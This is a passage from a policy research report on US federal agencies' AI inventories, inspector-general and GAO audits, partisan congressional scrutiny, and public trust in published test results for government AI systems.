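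Many inventory entries leave out information on managing risk. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register that rebuilds OMB's data file, found that only 16 of the 445 uses with the high-impact label had an established appeal process. Agencies had left the answer blank for 317. These figures overstate the neglect because the 445 include pilots and systems still in development, which don't have to answer. But Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

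### What the inventory counts and leaves out

The 445 high-impact uses make up 12 percent of the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, has 215 of them, or 48 percent. The Justice Department has 114 and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 55, so these three departments account for 86 percent of the total.

Estimates of growth since 2024 differ because they start from different totals. GovExec put the 2024 total at 1,757 uses, which makes the increase 105 percent. Brookings put the increase at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower total is probably an early count. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described the inventories as containing "more than 1,700" uses at the end of 2024, and late entries would have raised the count afterward.

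Even 69 percent exaggerates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the agency had started to list research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent. NASA also accounts for part of the fall in the share of risky uses, from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. It labeled only one of its uses high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 share would be 13.9 percent.

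Another 110 uses fall into a new 2025 category for AI that was "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be. Many agencies rebutted OMB's presumption by saying the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The Biden administration had used a broader test that covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome.

The change of wording had a modest effect on systems already in the inventory. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of the 207 with a risk label in 2024 kept one in 2025. The other 32 lost it. Nine of those were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight uses gained the label. The new test may matter more for systems that agencies have added since, which have no earlier label to compare.

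Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, disputes the reasoning behind the exemptions. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration. She cites a border surveillance tower that determines whether a moving object is a person and alerts agents if so. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed officers go, because agents cannot watch the whole border. This is a good argument because agents can check an alert when they arrive but have no way to check the places where the tower detected nothing.

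Her other example, an ICE tool called ELITE, is a closer case. According to DHS, ELITE extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers verify each lead before acting. Officers can check whether an address is right, but agents also use ELITE to map possible targets in an area, and verifying one address doesn't test the choice of area. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

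Some systems never reach the public list:

- Defense officials told GAO that their department, which like the intelligence agencies is exempt from reporting, had 378 AI uses as of February 2026. One system, Maven, picks out objects in images and video to help commanders locate them.
- Documents from a lawsuit indicate that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public inventory, according to Lawfare.
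- The DHS inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal list that it had kept off the public one without a formal justification, EconoTimes reported.
- Brookings notes that the inventory omits AI that DOGE tried to use.

Some of these gaps already existed under Biden. In December 2023, GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two months later, GAO reported that one of the two cybersecurity systems in DHS's inventory was not AI. DHS has since introduced a process for checking entries.

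### A ratio of scrutiny to risk

With these limits in mind, a simple calculation can compare the attention an agency gets with the risk it reports:

scrutiny ratio = agency's share of congressional letters and hearings on AI ÷ agency's share of high-impact uses

A ratio of 1 means that the attention an agency gets matches its reported risk. A higher ratio means it gets more than its share of attention, and a lower ratio means it gets less. The table's counts of AI uses are real, but its counts of congressional letters and hearings on AI are invented because nobody appears to have published real ones by agency.

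| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | Share of high-impact uses | Letters and hearings (invented, out of 100) | Scrutiny ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 48.3% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 25.6% | 15 | 0.6 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 12.4% | 40 | 3.2 |
| Treasury | 129 | 4 | 0.90% | 15 | 17 |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.45% | 15 | 33 |
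| All others | 2,116 | 55 | 12.4% | 5 | 0.4 |

The measure depends too heavily on how many uses an agency labels high-impact, as the last two departments show. Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, reported more AI than any other department but labeled only two uses high-impact. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, labeled four. With so few labels, an ordinary amount of attention produces a very high ratio. If Health and Human Services had labeled four uses, its ratio would have halved. The measure therefore makes agencies that avoid the label look more heavily scrutinized, relative to their risk, than agencies that apply it carefully.

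One agency's labeling choices also change the other agencies' ratios. If VA removed the label from 100 uses, Homeland Security's ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.5.

The number of high-impact uses would be a poor measure of harm even if every agency applied the label in the same way. VA's high-impact uses include software that summarizes clinical data, a cybersecurity tool and an automated voice for its call centers. Each counts as one use, as does Mobile Fortify, however many people officers scan with it. Some high-impact uses are still in development and haven't affected anybody. An agency can also list a large platform as a single use or as ten.

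Scrutiny is also hard to measure. A hearing takes far more work than a letter, so adding them together makes little sense. Some hearings are friendly. At a congressional hearing on the VA's AI, for example, one speaker praised a program that identifies veterans at high risk of suicide and looked forward to tools that would spare doctors paperwork. A count would have to separate friendly attention from inquiries into errors.

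The ratio would be more useful for tracking one agency over time, since an agency's labeling habits probably change slowly. Researchers could calculate it separately for Republican and Democratic letters, before and after January 2025. If the Republican ratio for the Treasury fell sharply and the Democratic ratio for Homeland Security rose sharply while each agency's number of high-impact uses stayed about the same, the cause would have to be something other than reported risk. Dividing by the number of people each agency's systems affect would be better still, and agencies could publish that number without revealing how the systems work.

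### Audits away from the party fights

Inspectors general have examined some AI systems that neither party has made a political issue. Their findings are a rough check on whether agencies that draw little political attention have safe systems.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allows them to enter patient information. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of such tools. Its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

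Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal app. Seventy-nine were clinical, and most of those were for drafting notes on patients. VA also has a tool called Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA labels the scribe high-impact, which requires testing and monitoring, but it didn't give the chat tools that label. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a medical record.

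The inspectors had no error rate for VA's own tools. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found that 1.5 percent of the output was made up. If uncorrected, 44 percent of those errors, or about 0.7 percent of all output, could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the relevant clinical sentences. Rates like these may be acceptable if doctors read every note carefully, but VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write.

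The inspectors then searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. The tools had very likely caused some problems, but the reporting form had no category for AI, and a safety manager would probably file a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that a chatbot had written the note. A legislator who waited for complaints would therefore not have learned of any problems.

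VA's health service agreed with two of the three recommendations and accepted the other in principle, with a target date of April 2027. The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts. They explained that this use wasn't high-impact because the tool was not the principal basis for their decisions, the same argument DHS makes for its border towers. The argument is more convincing for the inspectors, who checked the output against the originals, but "principal basis" can easily cover very different situations.

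The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, had even less in place. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, years after the requirement began, and its officials couldn't tell GAO why it hadn't published one earlier. According to FedScoop, the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. It therefore used AI without publishing an inventory through most of the Biden administration and into Trump's.

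*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI and that its AI governance board had never met. The agency's AI inventory also omitted a $300,000 pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, although the software might flag borrowers as fraudulent. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Congress had already given the agency some attention in May, when a House committee approved a bill that would require it to report on its AI every year, but the bill did not allege any wrongdoing.

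The Justice Department has more than twice as many high-impact AI uses as Homeland Security, and it had not finished all its required assessments when it published its inventory. Democrats and their allies are not the only critics. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* quotes Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute, who said it was extremely difficult to get a definite sense of how good the tools are or who is auditing them.

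### GAO's finding on Homeland Security

DHS gets the most attention, but its audit had a milder result. In February 2026, GAO found that the inventory DHS published in January contained the required information. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Levinson-Waldman directs a national security program at the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law institute.

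The two judgments conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. GAO checked whether the information was present, not whether any system was accurate or how it affected people. An agency can pass that check by writing that its monitoring is sufficient. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether a reader could judge the risk of a particular system, and they are plainly right that a reader cannot, given how little the entry for Mobile Fortify contains.

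DHS also revised the inventory after GAO's review, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described the changes in July. The department filled in most of the missing answers on risk management, three months late. But CBP removed the high-impact label from an app that lets travelers verify their identity, gave no reason, and deleted the answers it had already published. ICE moved a license plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot" and also deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress." Small pilots are exempt from the requirements.

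Some of the changes revealed information rather than hiding it. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one of its tools as high-impact and described the safeguards. ICE disclosed the supplier and risks of a translation tool for immigration interviews, though according to the agency's own dates, the tool had already been in use for a year. A neutral auditor who confirms that a form is complete can reassure people who trust the agency, but will do very little to reassure those who don't.

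### Is party control itself a risk?

So far this comparison has treated risk as a property of the software, and a defender of partisan scrutiny can object that it isn't. The argument runs as follows:

1. The harm a system does depends on what officials use it for and which safeguards they keep, as well as on how the software works.
2. The party in power controls both.
3. The parties disagree about which errors are worst.
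4. So a legislator can reasonably consider the same software more dangerous when the other party runs it, and examine it more closely.

The first premise is hard to deny. New officials can change several of the formula's inputs, including how many people a system reaches, how easily those people can appeal, and how much an error harms them. They can even change the error rate by accepting weaker matches or by using a tool built for airports on the street.

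Recent evidence supports the second premise. In the fall of 2026, DHS quietly replaced its January 2025 AI policy, which dated from the last days of the Biden administration. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the new version removed language on equity and underserved communities. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it complies with them. Most importantly, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses.

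One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals, and DHS kept it almost unchanged. The month the policy took effect, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crimes in advance. ICE says the rules apply to any AI the contractor uses. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that it needs no independent review and has no expiration date. A Democrat who trusted the ban in 2024 therefore has good reason to trust it less now.

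Still, officials keep some rules when the presidency changes hands. OMB kept most of the Biden administration's safeguards, and most of the uses that Brookings could match kept their risk label. Premise 2 is well supported for immigration enforcement but less so for, say, a program that summarizes medical records.

The third premise concerns the threshold of 70 in the example of the app and the benefits program. A legislator who thinks a wrongful stop is 100 times as bad as a lost payment should worry more about the app, while one who thinks it is 20 times as bad should worry more about the benefits program. Neither is irrational. The parties may also weigh audit errors differently, with one most concerned about unjustified audits and the other about tax cheats who get away.

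The objection explains much about the IRS and ICE cases, because ICE had begun using face recognition on the street and the IRS had lost a quarter of its staff.

This argument doesn't explain the lack of attention to the VA's chat tools. Both parties care about veterans, and a wrong diagnosis is equally bad whoever is president, so if the argument were right, both should have looked into the tools. It also doesn't explain why Republicans were silent about federal access to financial records after Trump returned, unless they trusted his officials.

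Government systems also outlast the officials who run them. In February 2019, under Trump, ICE introduced the Hurricane Score, which rated how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. It was still listed when Trump returned to office after Biden, and ICE retired it only in 2026. Legislators who believe the other party will misuse such a system should want limits on it while their own party can impose them, because the other party will eventually inherit it. In practice, legislators mostly ask for limits after they have lost control of the agency, when they are least able to get them.

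Finally, a legislator who thinks a wrongful stop is 100 times as bad as a lost payment still can't rank the systems that cause them without knowing how many of each occur, and agencies publish neither figure. So partisan scrutiny may be reasonable in principle, but nobody in either party has been able to do the calculation that would justify it.

Researchers could test how far the objection holds by taking the 175 uses that kept a risk label in both years, removing any whose purpose or safeguards changed, and counting each party's letters about the rest before and after January 2025. If the party writing most of the letters still changed, differences in how officials run the systems could not be the reason. Researchers might find few letters, since Congress ignores most of these systems under any president. The Hurricane Score would be an easy place to start, because ICE used it under both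 parties and its name is simple to search for.

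## Whether published test results change minds in both parties

Agencies publish almost no error rates for their AI systems, so voters and legislators mostly argue about who runs a system and what it is for. Published test results could give them firmer evidence to discuss, if people in both parties believed the results. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether they would, so this section must rely on polls about testing and experiments on related questions.

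### Both parties say they want testing

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from July 30 to August 7, 2025. Unlike in an ordinary poll, respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal before giving an opinion, so their answers are less likely to be snap judgments. Experts on each side of the debate check the briefing and arguments.

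The proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people in fields such as health care, housing and employment. Eighty-four percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted such programs to pass a government-run test before deployment. Eighty-two percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats supported letting the government audit programs already in use and require fixes. The White House had just published a plan that recommended against regulating AI, so the Republicans who supported these proposals were disagreeing with their own party's administration. The briefing compared the tests to those for new drugs, which may have raised support in both parties.

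Groups that want more regulation have found similar majorities. In a May 2026 poll for ARI (2026), a campaign group, 71 percent of 750 Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans preferred a formal safety review of advanced models to "light-touch oversight". The institute also campaigns for regulation, and in its *New Polling* (2026) an official of the AI Policy Network, which presses Congress for AI laws, calls the institute's surveys "our polling".

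AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the differences between the parties as negligible. That depends on the question. The same respondents answered all four of these:

| What the question described | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing that the federal government already does with AI companies | 56% | 65% |
| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% |
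| A bill in Congress requiring companies to test | 72% | 72% |
| A review like the one for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |

Republican support varied by 8 points across versions of the question, and Democratic support by 20. Democrats were least supportive of the two versions that described something Trump's government was doing or considering. They may have distrusted the tester, but those versions also included a warning that the government might gain too much influence or control, and each party's margin of error is at least five points.

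People can want rules without trusting whoever would apply them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to support regulating it, but support was unrelated to ideology or trust in government. The analysis pooled all seven countries, so it could hide a party gap in one of them, and American polls do find a party gap on regulation. Still, the result fits the American pattern, in which support for testing is more consistent than trust in government.

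Some of these surveys also covered government uses of AI, such as policing and warfare. But the questions on testing weren't specifically about government agencies' AI, where the agency running a system might also test it.

### Four steps from a result to a changed mind

A test result can change someone's mind only if it reaches them, they understand and believe it, and it is relevant to their objection. Only a few people may meet all of these conditions, and party can affect how many do.

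As an invented example, suppose an agency reports that its software makes few mistakes. Of 1,000 supporters of each party, 200 hear about the report and 100 of those understand it. Of those 100, 80 believe it in the president's party and 40 in the other party. If half of the believers had been worried about mistakes, the report reassures 40 people in the president's party and 20 in the other. It reduces worry in both parties but widens the gap between them.

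Test results can easily fail to reach the public, as happened with police face recognition in Britain. On the University of Reading's research blog, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray cite tests by the UK's National Physical Laboratory in which the system police use to search their databases returned the right identity 99 percent of the time. But only about 10 percent of the 1,001 people they surveyed in England and Wales in January 2026 felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when the technology is used. About 55 percent trusted the police to use it responsibly, down from 63 percent in a UK-wide survey in 2020, although the technology had improved a great deal in between. Either most people hadn't heard about the improvement, or they were judging responsible use by something other than accuracy.

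Published test results can be hard to understand. Ritchie and Gray also cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the 16 best algorithms miss fewer than 1 percent of the people they should find and wrongly flag 0.3 percent of the others. If police used an algorithm this good to scan 100,000 passersby, ten of whom were wanted, it would find nearly all ten but also flag about 300 innocent people, so about 97 percent of its alerts would be wrong. Police can set a stricter threshold, but a report that gave only the miss rate would be accurate and very misleading. Publishers can't assume that readers will work this out, since only about half of the respondents in the German parking permit experiment correctly compared two success rates.

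Party matters most in whether people believe the results. Fewer than half of Americans trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), and the news often supplies a partisan cue along with the finding. Burnitt and colleagues found that Democrats trusted identical evidence on crop spraying less when it came from Trump's administration. They also searched television news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 and found that in 37 percent of the cases where a program mentioned an agency's regulation, it named a presidential administration within the same 15 seconds. Even if an agency publishes a neutral table of error rates, it can't prevent news programs from attributing the table to the Trump administration.

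### Information changed views where experience didn't

The strongest evidence for publishing test results comes from a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). The preregistration, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), set out three competing predictions about how information would affect people's views. People might change their views in the direction the information supported regardless of what they thought before, change them only when it suited their existing views, or not change them at all.

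The experiment ran in three waves:

1. In February 2023, American workers on an online marketplace for small jobs said how far they supported using algorithms instead of human officials for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols.
2. Three days later they could return for a paid task. Margalit and Raviv told some that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a named employee had. Some got the better-paid job they wanted and others didn't. In fact everyone did the same work, which was to rate eight expert comments. The comments were mostly favorable to AI, mostly unfavorable to AI, or about fashion.
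3. Four to seven days after that, what looked like a different employer asked for their views on government algorithms again. In all, 1,502 people finished.

Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and less careful, but it had no statistically significant effect on their views on government AI. The difference was at most 0.01 on the researchers' index of support.

Reading favorable comments raised support by about 0.045 on the same index. This is a small average shift, since the index appears to run from 0 to 1, but the effect was larger on some questions. Workers who read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read unfavorable comments were 8 points less likely. Skeptics became more favorable after reading good news about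 AI, and supporters became less favorable after reading bad news, the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts.

The comments that workers found most persuasive suggest that publishing test results could help change minds. Among workers who read comments favorable to AI, 26 percent chose one about its accuracy, while only 7 percent chose one saying that AI is more consistent than emotional or tired humans.

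However, the experiment left out the hardest parts of changing minds with published test results. Margalit and Raviv paid people to read the comments and explain which was most convincing, so the information was certain to reach them. The comments were experts' general predictions about AI and did not mention a test of a particular system, an agency or a president. The "prior beliefs" that people overcame were their views on algorithms, and Margalit and Raviv divided workers at the midpoint of earlier support for government AI, not by party.

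They also warn that timing may explain the result. ChatGPT was a few months old, only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with it, and Democrats and Republicans didn't differ significantly in their views on AI in public policy. People may have been open to new information partly because politicians hadn't yet told them what to think. Margalit described the opportunity for a cross-party coalition as "perhaps only a temporary one."

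That opportunity has since narrowed because the parties' views of AI companies have moved apart. But views of AI companies aren't the same as views of AI in a benefits office, so the opportunity may remain for systems that no politician has attacked.

### Accuracy, access and explanation

An accurate system can still be unacceptable to people. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) showed 1,213 American adults five proposals each for a government algorithm, varying nine features at random. The researchers had expected accuracy, transparency and in-house development to make an algorithm more acceptable. The features that stood out were an explanation of the decision, notice that an algorithm was involved, a chance to be heard and a human in the process. Accuracy mattered most when people judged whether the algorithm was efficient, and the policy area mattered most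 when they judged whether it was fair or acceptable.

An error rate mainly helps people judge a program's efficiency. Someone who thinks the program shouldn't exist, or who wants to be able to contest its decisions, will learn little from it.

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of transparency that officials often treat as one. Accessibility means that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability means that the people affected learn why it reached its decision. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the official handling the case. The effects varied between the two scenarios. According to FORRT's atlas of replication studies, a 2025 replication in China also found that explanation helps, but found that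 access matters too, so the value people put on access may depend on the country.

A welfare claimant can learn from published test results that the software wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people, for example, but not whether she is one of them. The results may be more useful to a journalist or a legislator, who has to judge the program as a whole.

Honest disclosure can also reduce trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom with scenarios about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Trust in government rose when the scenario described efficiency gains from AI, though people felt they had less control. Trust and the feeling of control fell sharply when the scenario stressed that officials couldn't assess the AI's decisions, that the government would find it hard to stop using the system,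 or that citizens couldn't challenge the outcome.

In the American policing survey by Schiff and colleagues, by contrast, an agency's admission that it lacked resources made almost no difference. Perhaps people care more about losing the ability to object than about an agency's competence. An agency that wants to be trusted has a reason to publish only its efficiency gains, which gives readers in the opposing party a reason to suspect that it left out other results.

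### How people fit results to their beliefs

Acland and Lerman (2020), in *United in States of Dissatisfaction*, are less optimistic than Margalit and Raviv. In survey experiments on schools, waste management, emergency medical services and criminal justice, they told some respondents how good a service was but not whether the government or a private firm ran it. They told others who ran it but gave them only vague information about its quality. Both groups filled in the missing information to match what they already believed about government. Party and ideology played a role, but so did people's general view of government competence, which is as low among some Democrats as it is among Republicans.

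The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to. Margalit and Raviv gave people clear arguments about one thing, and their views changed. Acland and Lerman left some information out, and people filled it in with their own beliefs. Agencies should therefore leave less unstated. An inventory entry that merely calls the monitoring sufficient, as the one for Mobile Fortify does, lets supporters assume it is good and opponents assume it is a sham. A figure with a sample size and a date leaves less room for either assumption.

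Even when a test result is clear, people can disagree about who deserves credit. A reader who thinks the government is incompetent may credit the contractor if a fraud detection program works well, but take a bad result as proof that the government can't run anything.

People may also agree on a finding but disagree about the remedy. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,193 participants in total, on algorithms for hiring and criminal justice. Whatever their politics, participants disliked algorithms that favored privileged groups and liked ones that ignored group membership. They disagreed about algorithms that favor historically marginalized groups to redress past harm. A test showing that the IRS's software picks Black taxpayers for audits too often might trouble both parties. If the agency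 responded by adjusting scores by race, it would probably lose the support of many conservatives whom the test had persuaded.

### Election audits as the nearest comparison

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown people an audit, certificate or impact assessment of an AI system and reported their responses by party. The closest evidence is research on election audits, where officials recount a sample of ballots to check the machines.

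Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023). Respondents compared pairs of counties whose audits differed in features such as size, findings and publicity, and chose the county whose election inspired more confidence. Posting the results publicly raised confidence most, and keeping them secret lowered it most. Auditing 10 percent of the ballots inspired more confidence than auditing 1 percent. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots made no consistent difference.

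In a separate test, telling people that an audit had confirmed the winner did not raise their confidence. Also telling them the size of the error, either 0.02 percent or 1 percent of the vote, slightly raised their confidence that the right candidate had won. An agency that fears publishing a small error rate may therefore be worrying too much.

Democrats and Republicans responded alike to most features of the audits, even though Republicans thought elections were much less accurate. But Republicans and independents had more confidence in audits by outside contractors, while Democrats had less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the reviews of the 2020 election that Republican legislators in Arizona and Wisconsin commissioned from outsiders, which Democrats attacked as partisan. Republicans were also more likely to trust an election if a Republican had won, and Democrats were less likely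 to.

These findings apply only partly to AI. An election audit checks exactly what doubters question: whether the count was right. A few miscounted ballots also harm nobody if the winner stays the same, while each error by a benefits program affects a particular person. People might well be less forgiving of 100 mistakes found in an audit of an AI system.

### Would a test result change minds about ICE's app?

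It would be much harder for published test results to change minds about Mobile Fortify than about the algorithms in Margalit and Raviv's survey, because opinions of the agency are already fixed along party lines. PRRI found that 76 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats favored increasing its funding. Opinions of the technology are dividing too. In August 2025, Republican voters were 12 points more likely than Democrats to support face recognition in general, and the gap was growing, according to Morning Consult (2025).

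In the experiment, information shifted opinions on food stamps, homeless shelters and building enforcement, but had little effect on parole and restraining orders, where support for algorithms was lowest to begin with. Decisions that can lead to detention or deportation are closer to parole and restraining orders, which is another reason for caution.

People may also object more to where the government uses face recognition than to its accuracy. Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, found that Americans were generally comfortable with the government using it for serious crimes and at airports, even after reading negative information about its accuracy. But many didn't want the government scanning people merely for being on a public street, which is where ICE uses its app, and better accuracy wouldn't answer that objection.

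A good test result would therefore reassure few Democrats, and a bad one would probably change few Republicans' minds about immigration enforcement. A count of American citizens whom the app had wrongly identified might have more effect, since people in both parties worry about how they themselves would be treated. That is a guess, because ICE has published no such count and nobody has tested how people would react to one.

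Publishing the results could still be popular, even if they changed no minds. Change Research's *Public Divides Over ICE Mirror Washington Standoff as DHS Shuts Down* (2026) reports near-universal support among 1,741 registered voters for measures such as body cameras and training requirements for ICE. Partisan gaps appeared on questions about the agency's size and authority. A legislator could probably win votes from both parties more easily for requiring agencies to publish error rates than for banning the app.

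Test results should be more persuasive for software that scores benefit claims or picks tax returns to audit, because few people have made up their minds about it. But few people will hear about those results, since the press rarely covers such systems. Agencies could send the results directly to the people affected. A letter could tell a claimant that software flagged her file, how often the software is wrong and how to appeal. She would have a strong reason to read it, and it would give her the notice and the chance to be heard that Haim and Yogev's respondents wanted.

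## Who can evaluate government AI and be believed by both parties

A claimant told by letter that the software is wrong 2 percent of the time has to trust whoever calculated that figure. As the crop-spraying experiment suggests, who does the testing can matter as much as how clearly they report the results. An evaluator can also fail before it publishes anything, because agencies can refuse it records and a president can fire its head. Even a finished evaluation may not persuade the opposing party if that party thinks the evaluator measured the wrong thing.

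### Four kinds of evaluator

In the United States, the agency that runs an AI system can test it, as can the agency's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or an outside technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody appears to have polled trust in inspectors general, GAO or NIST by party, so the evidence on whether both parties trust them is indirect.

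| Evaluator | Who chooses its head | What it can see | Who can stop it | Evidence on trust by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | The president | Its own systems, but not always those it buys | Its own officials | Trust in agency information moves with the presidency |
| Inspector general | At large agencies, the president, with Senate approval | All agency records, by law | The president | Senators of both parties questioned the 2025 firings |
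| GAO | The president, after a congressional commission suggests names, with Senate approval | Agency records, by law | Congress, or agencies that don't answer | The Senate confirmed its right to sue by 99 votes to 0 |
| NIST | The president, with Senate approval | Algorithms that developers submit | The president or the commerce secretary | Little partisan dispute over its face recognition tests |

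An agency knows its system best and can test it before it harms anyone. But the reviewer who checks the impact assessment and the chief AI officer who can waive the test both work for the agency. If an agency buys software without access to the code, model or data, OMB lets it test the software by querying it and observing the outputs, or by sending test data to the vendor and collecting the results. Trust in federal information shifts when the presidency changes parties, so a self-test will probably reassure mainly the president's supporters.

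Inspectors general don't run the programs they examine, and they have produced some of the best evidence on government AI, including the findings on VA's chat tools. They can be fired, and their independence has other limits too. For example, the homeland security secretary can block an audit that would expose intelligence or a criminal investigation, but must explain the decision to Congress.

GAO is safer from the president because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The last one retired in December 2025, and GAO still had an acting head in October 2026, according to Will (2026), *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. Trump can therefore nominate someone who would serve into the 2040s, but the nominee will need Democratic votes in the new Senate. Congress can also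 weaken GAO by cutting its budget. House Republicans proposed cutting it by about half in 2025, but the proposal did not become law.

NIST tests face recognition by running many developers' algorithms on the same collections of photographs. A low score reflects badly on the developer, not the president, which may be why the tests have caused little partisan argument. However, NIST doesn't test how agencies use the algorithms. It has no power to demand the logs of Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app used by immigration officers, so it can't measure how often officers misidentify people on the street.

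NIST is also part of the Commerce Department. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on AI risk. Hiring a private firm may not solve the problem either, because Republicans and Democrats in the survey on election audits disagreed about outside contractors.

### When agencies don't answer GAO

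To check an AI system, an auditor needs to know which data the system can reach, who can use it and what those users can change. GAO asked six agencies for similar records about their DOGE teams. That audit wasn't about AI, but an AI audit could run into the same obstacles.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reported in September, after 18 months, that DOGE teams at four agencies had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. GAO couldn't determine whether team members could view or change that information. The SBA and VA did not answer its questions about access, and neither they nor the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent any information about security controls. The other agencies sent partial information. GAO reported that the Education Department, for example, supplied signed security rules for five of its six DOGE team members and ignored repeated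 requests for the sixth.

Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). The members who requested the audit were all Democrats. GAO replied that it had ample authority. Its case looks strong, since the law also lets it start evaluations on its own initiative.

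NOAA's argument would do the most damage under unified government, when the president's allies chair every committee and seldom ask for audits that might embarrass him. Most requests to GAO would then come from people it couldn't help. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, so this objection will no longer apply to their requests, but a future Democratic administration could raise it against requests from Republicans.

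When GAO studied cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bureau's head dismissed the work as done "at the behest of hyper-partisan Democrat members," according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO officials listed OMB, which writes the federal rules on AI, and the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA and NIST, among the least cooperative agencies. GAO also found that ten agencies answered late or not at all in a separate DOGE-related audit of ethics training and financial disclosures.

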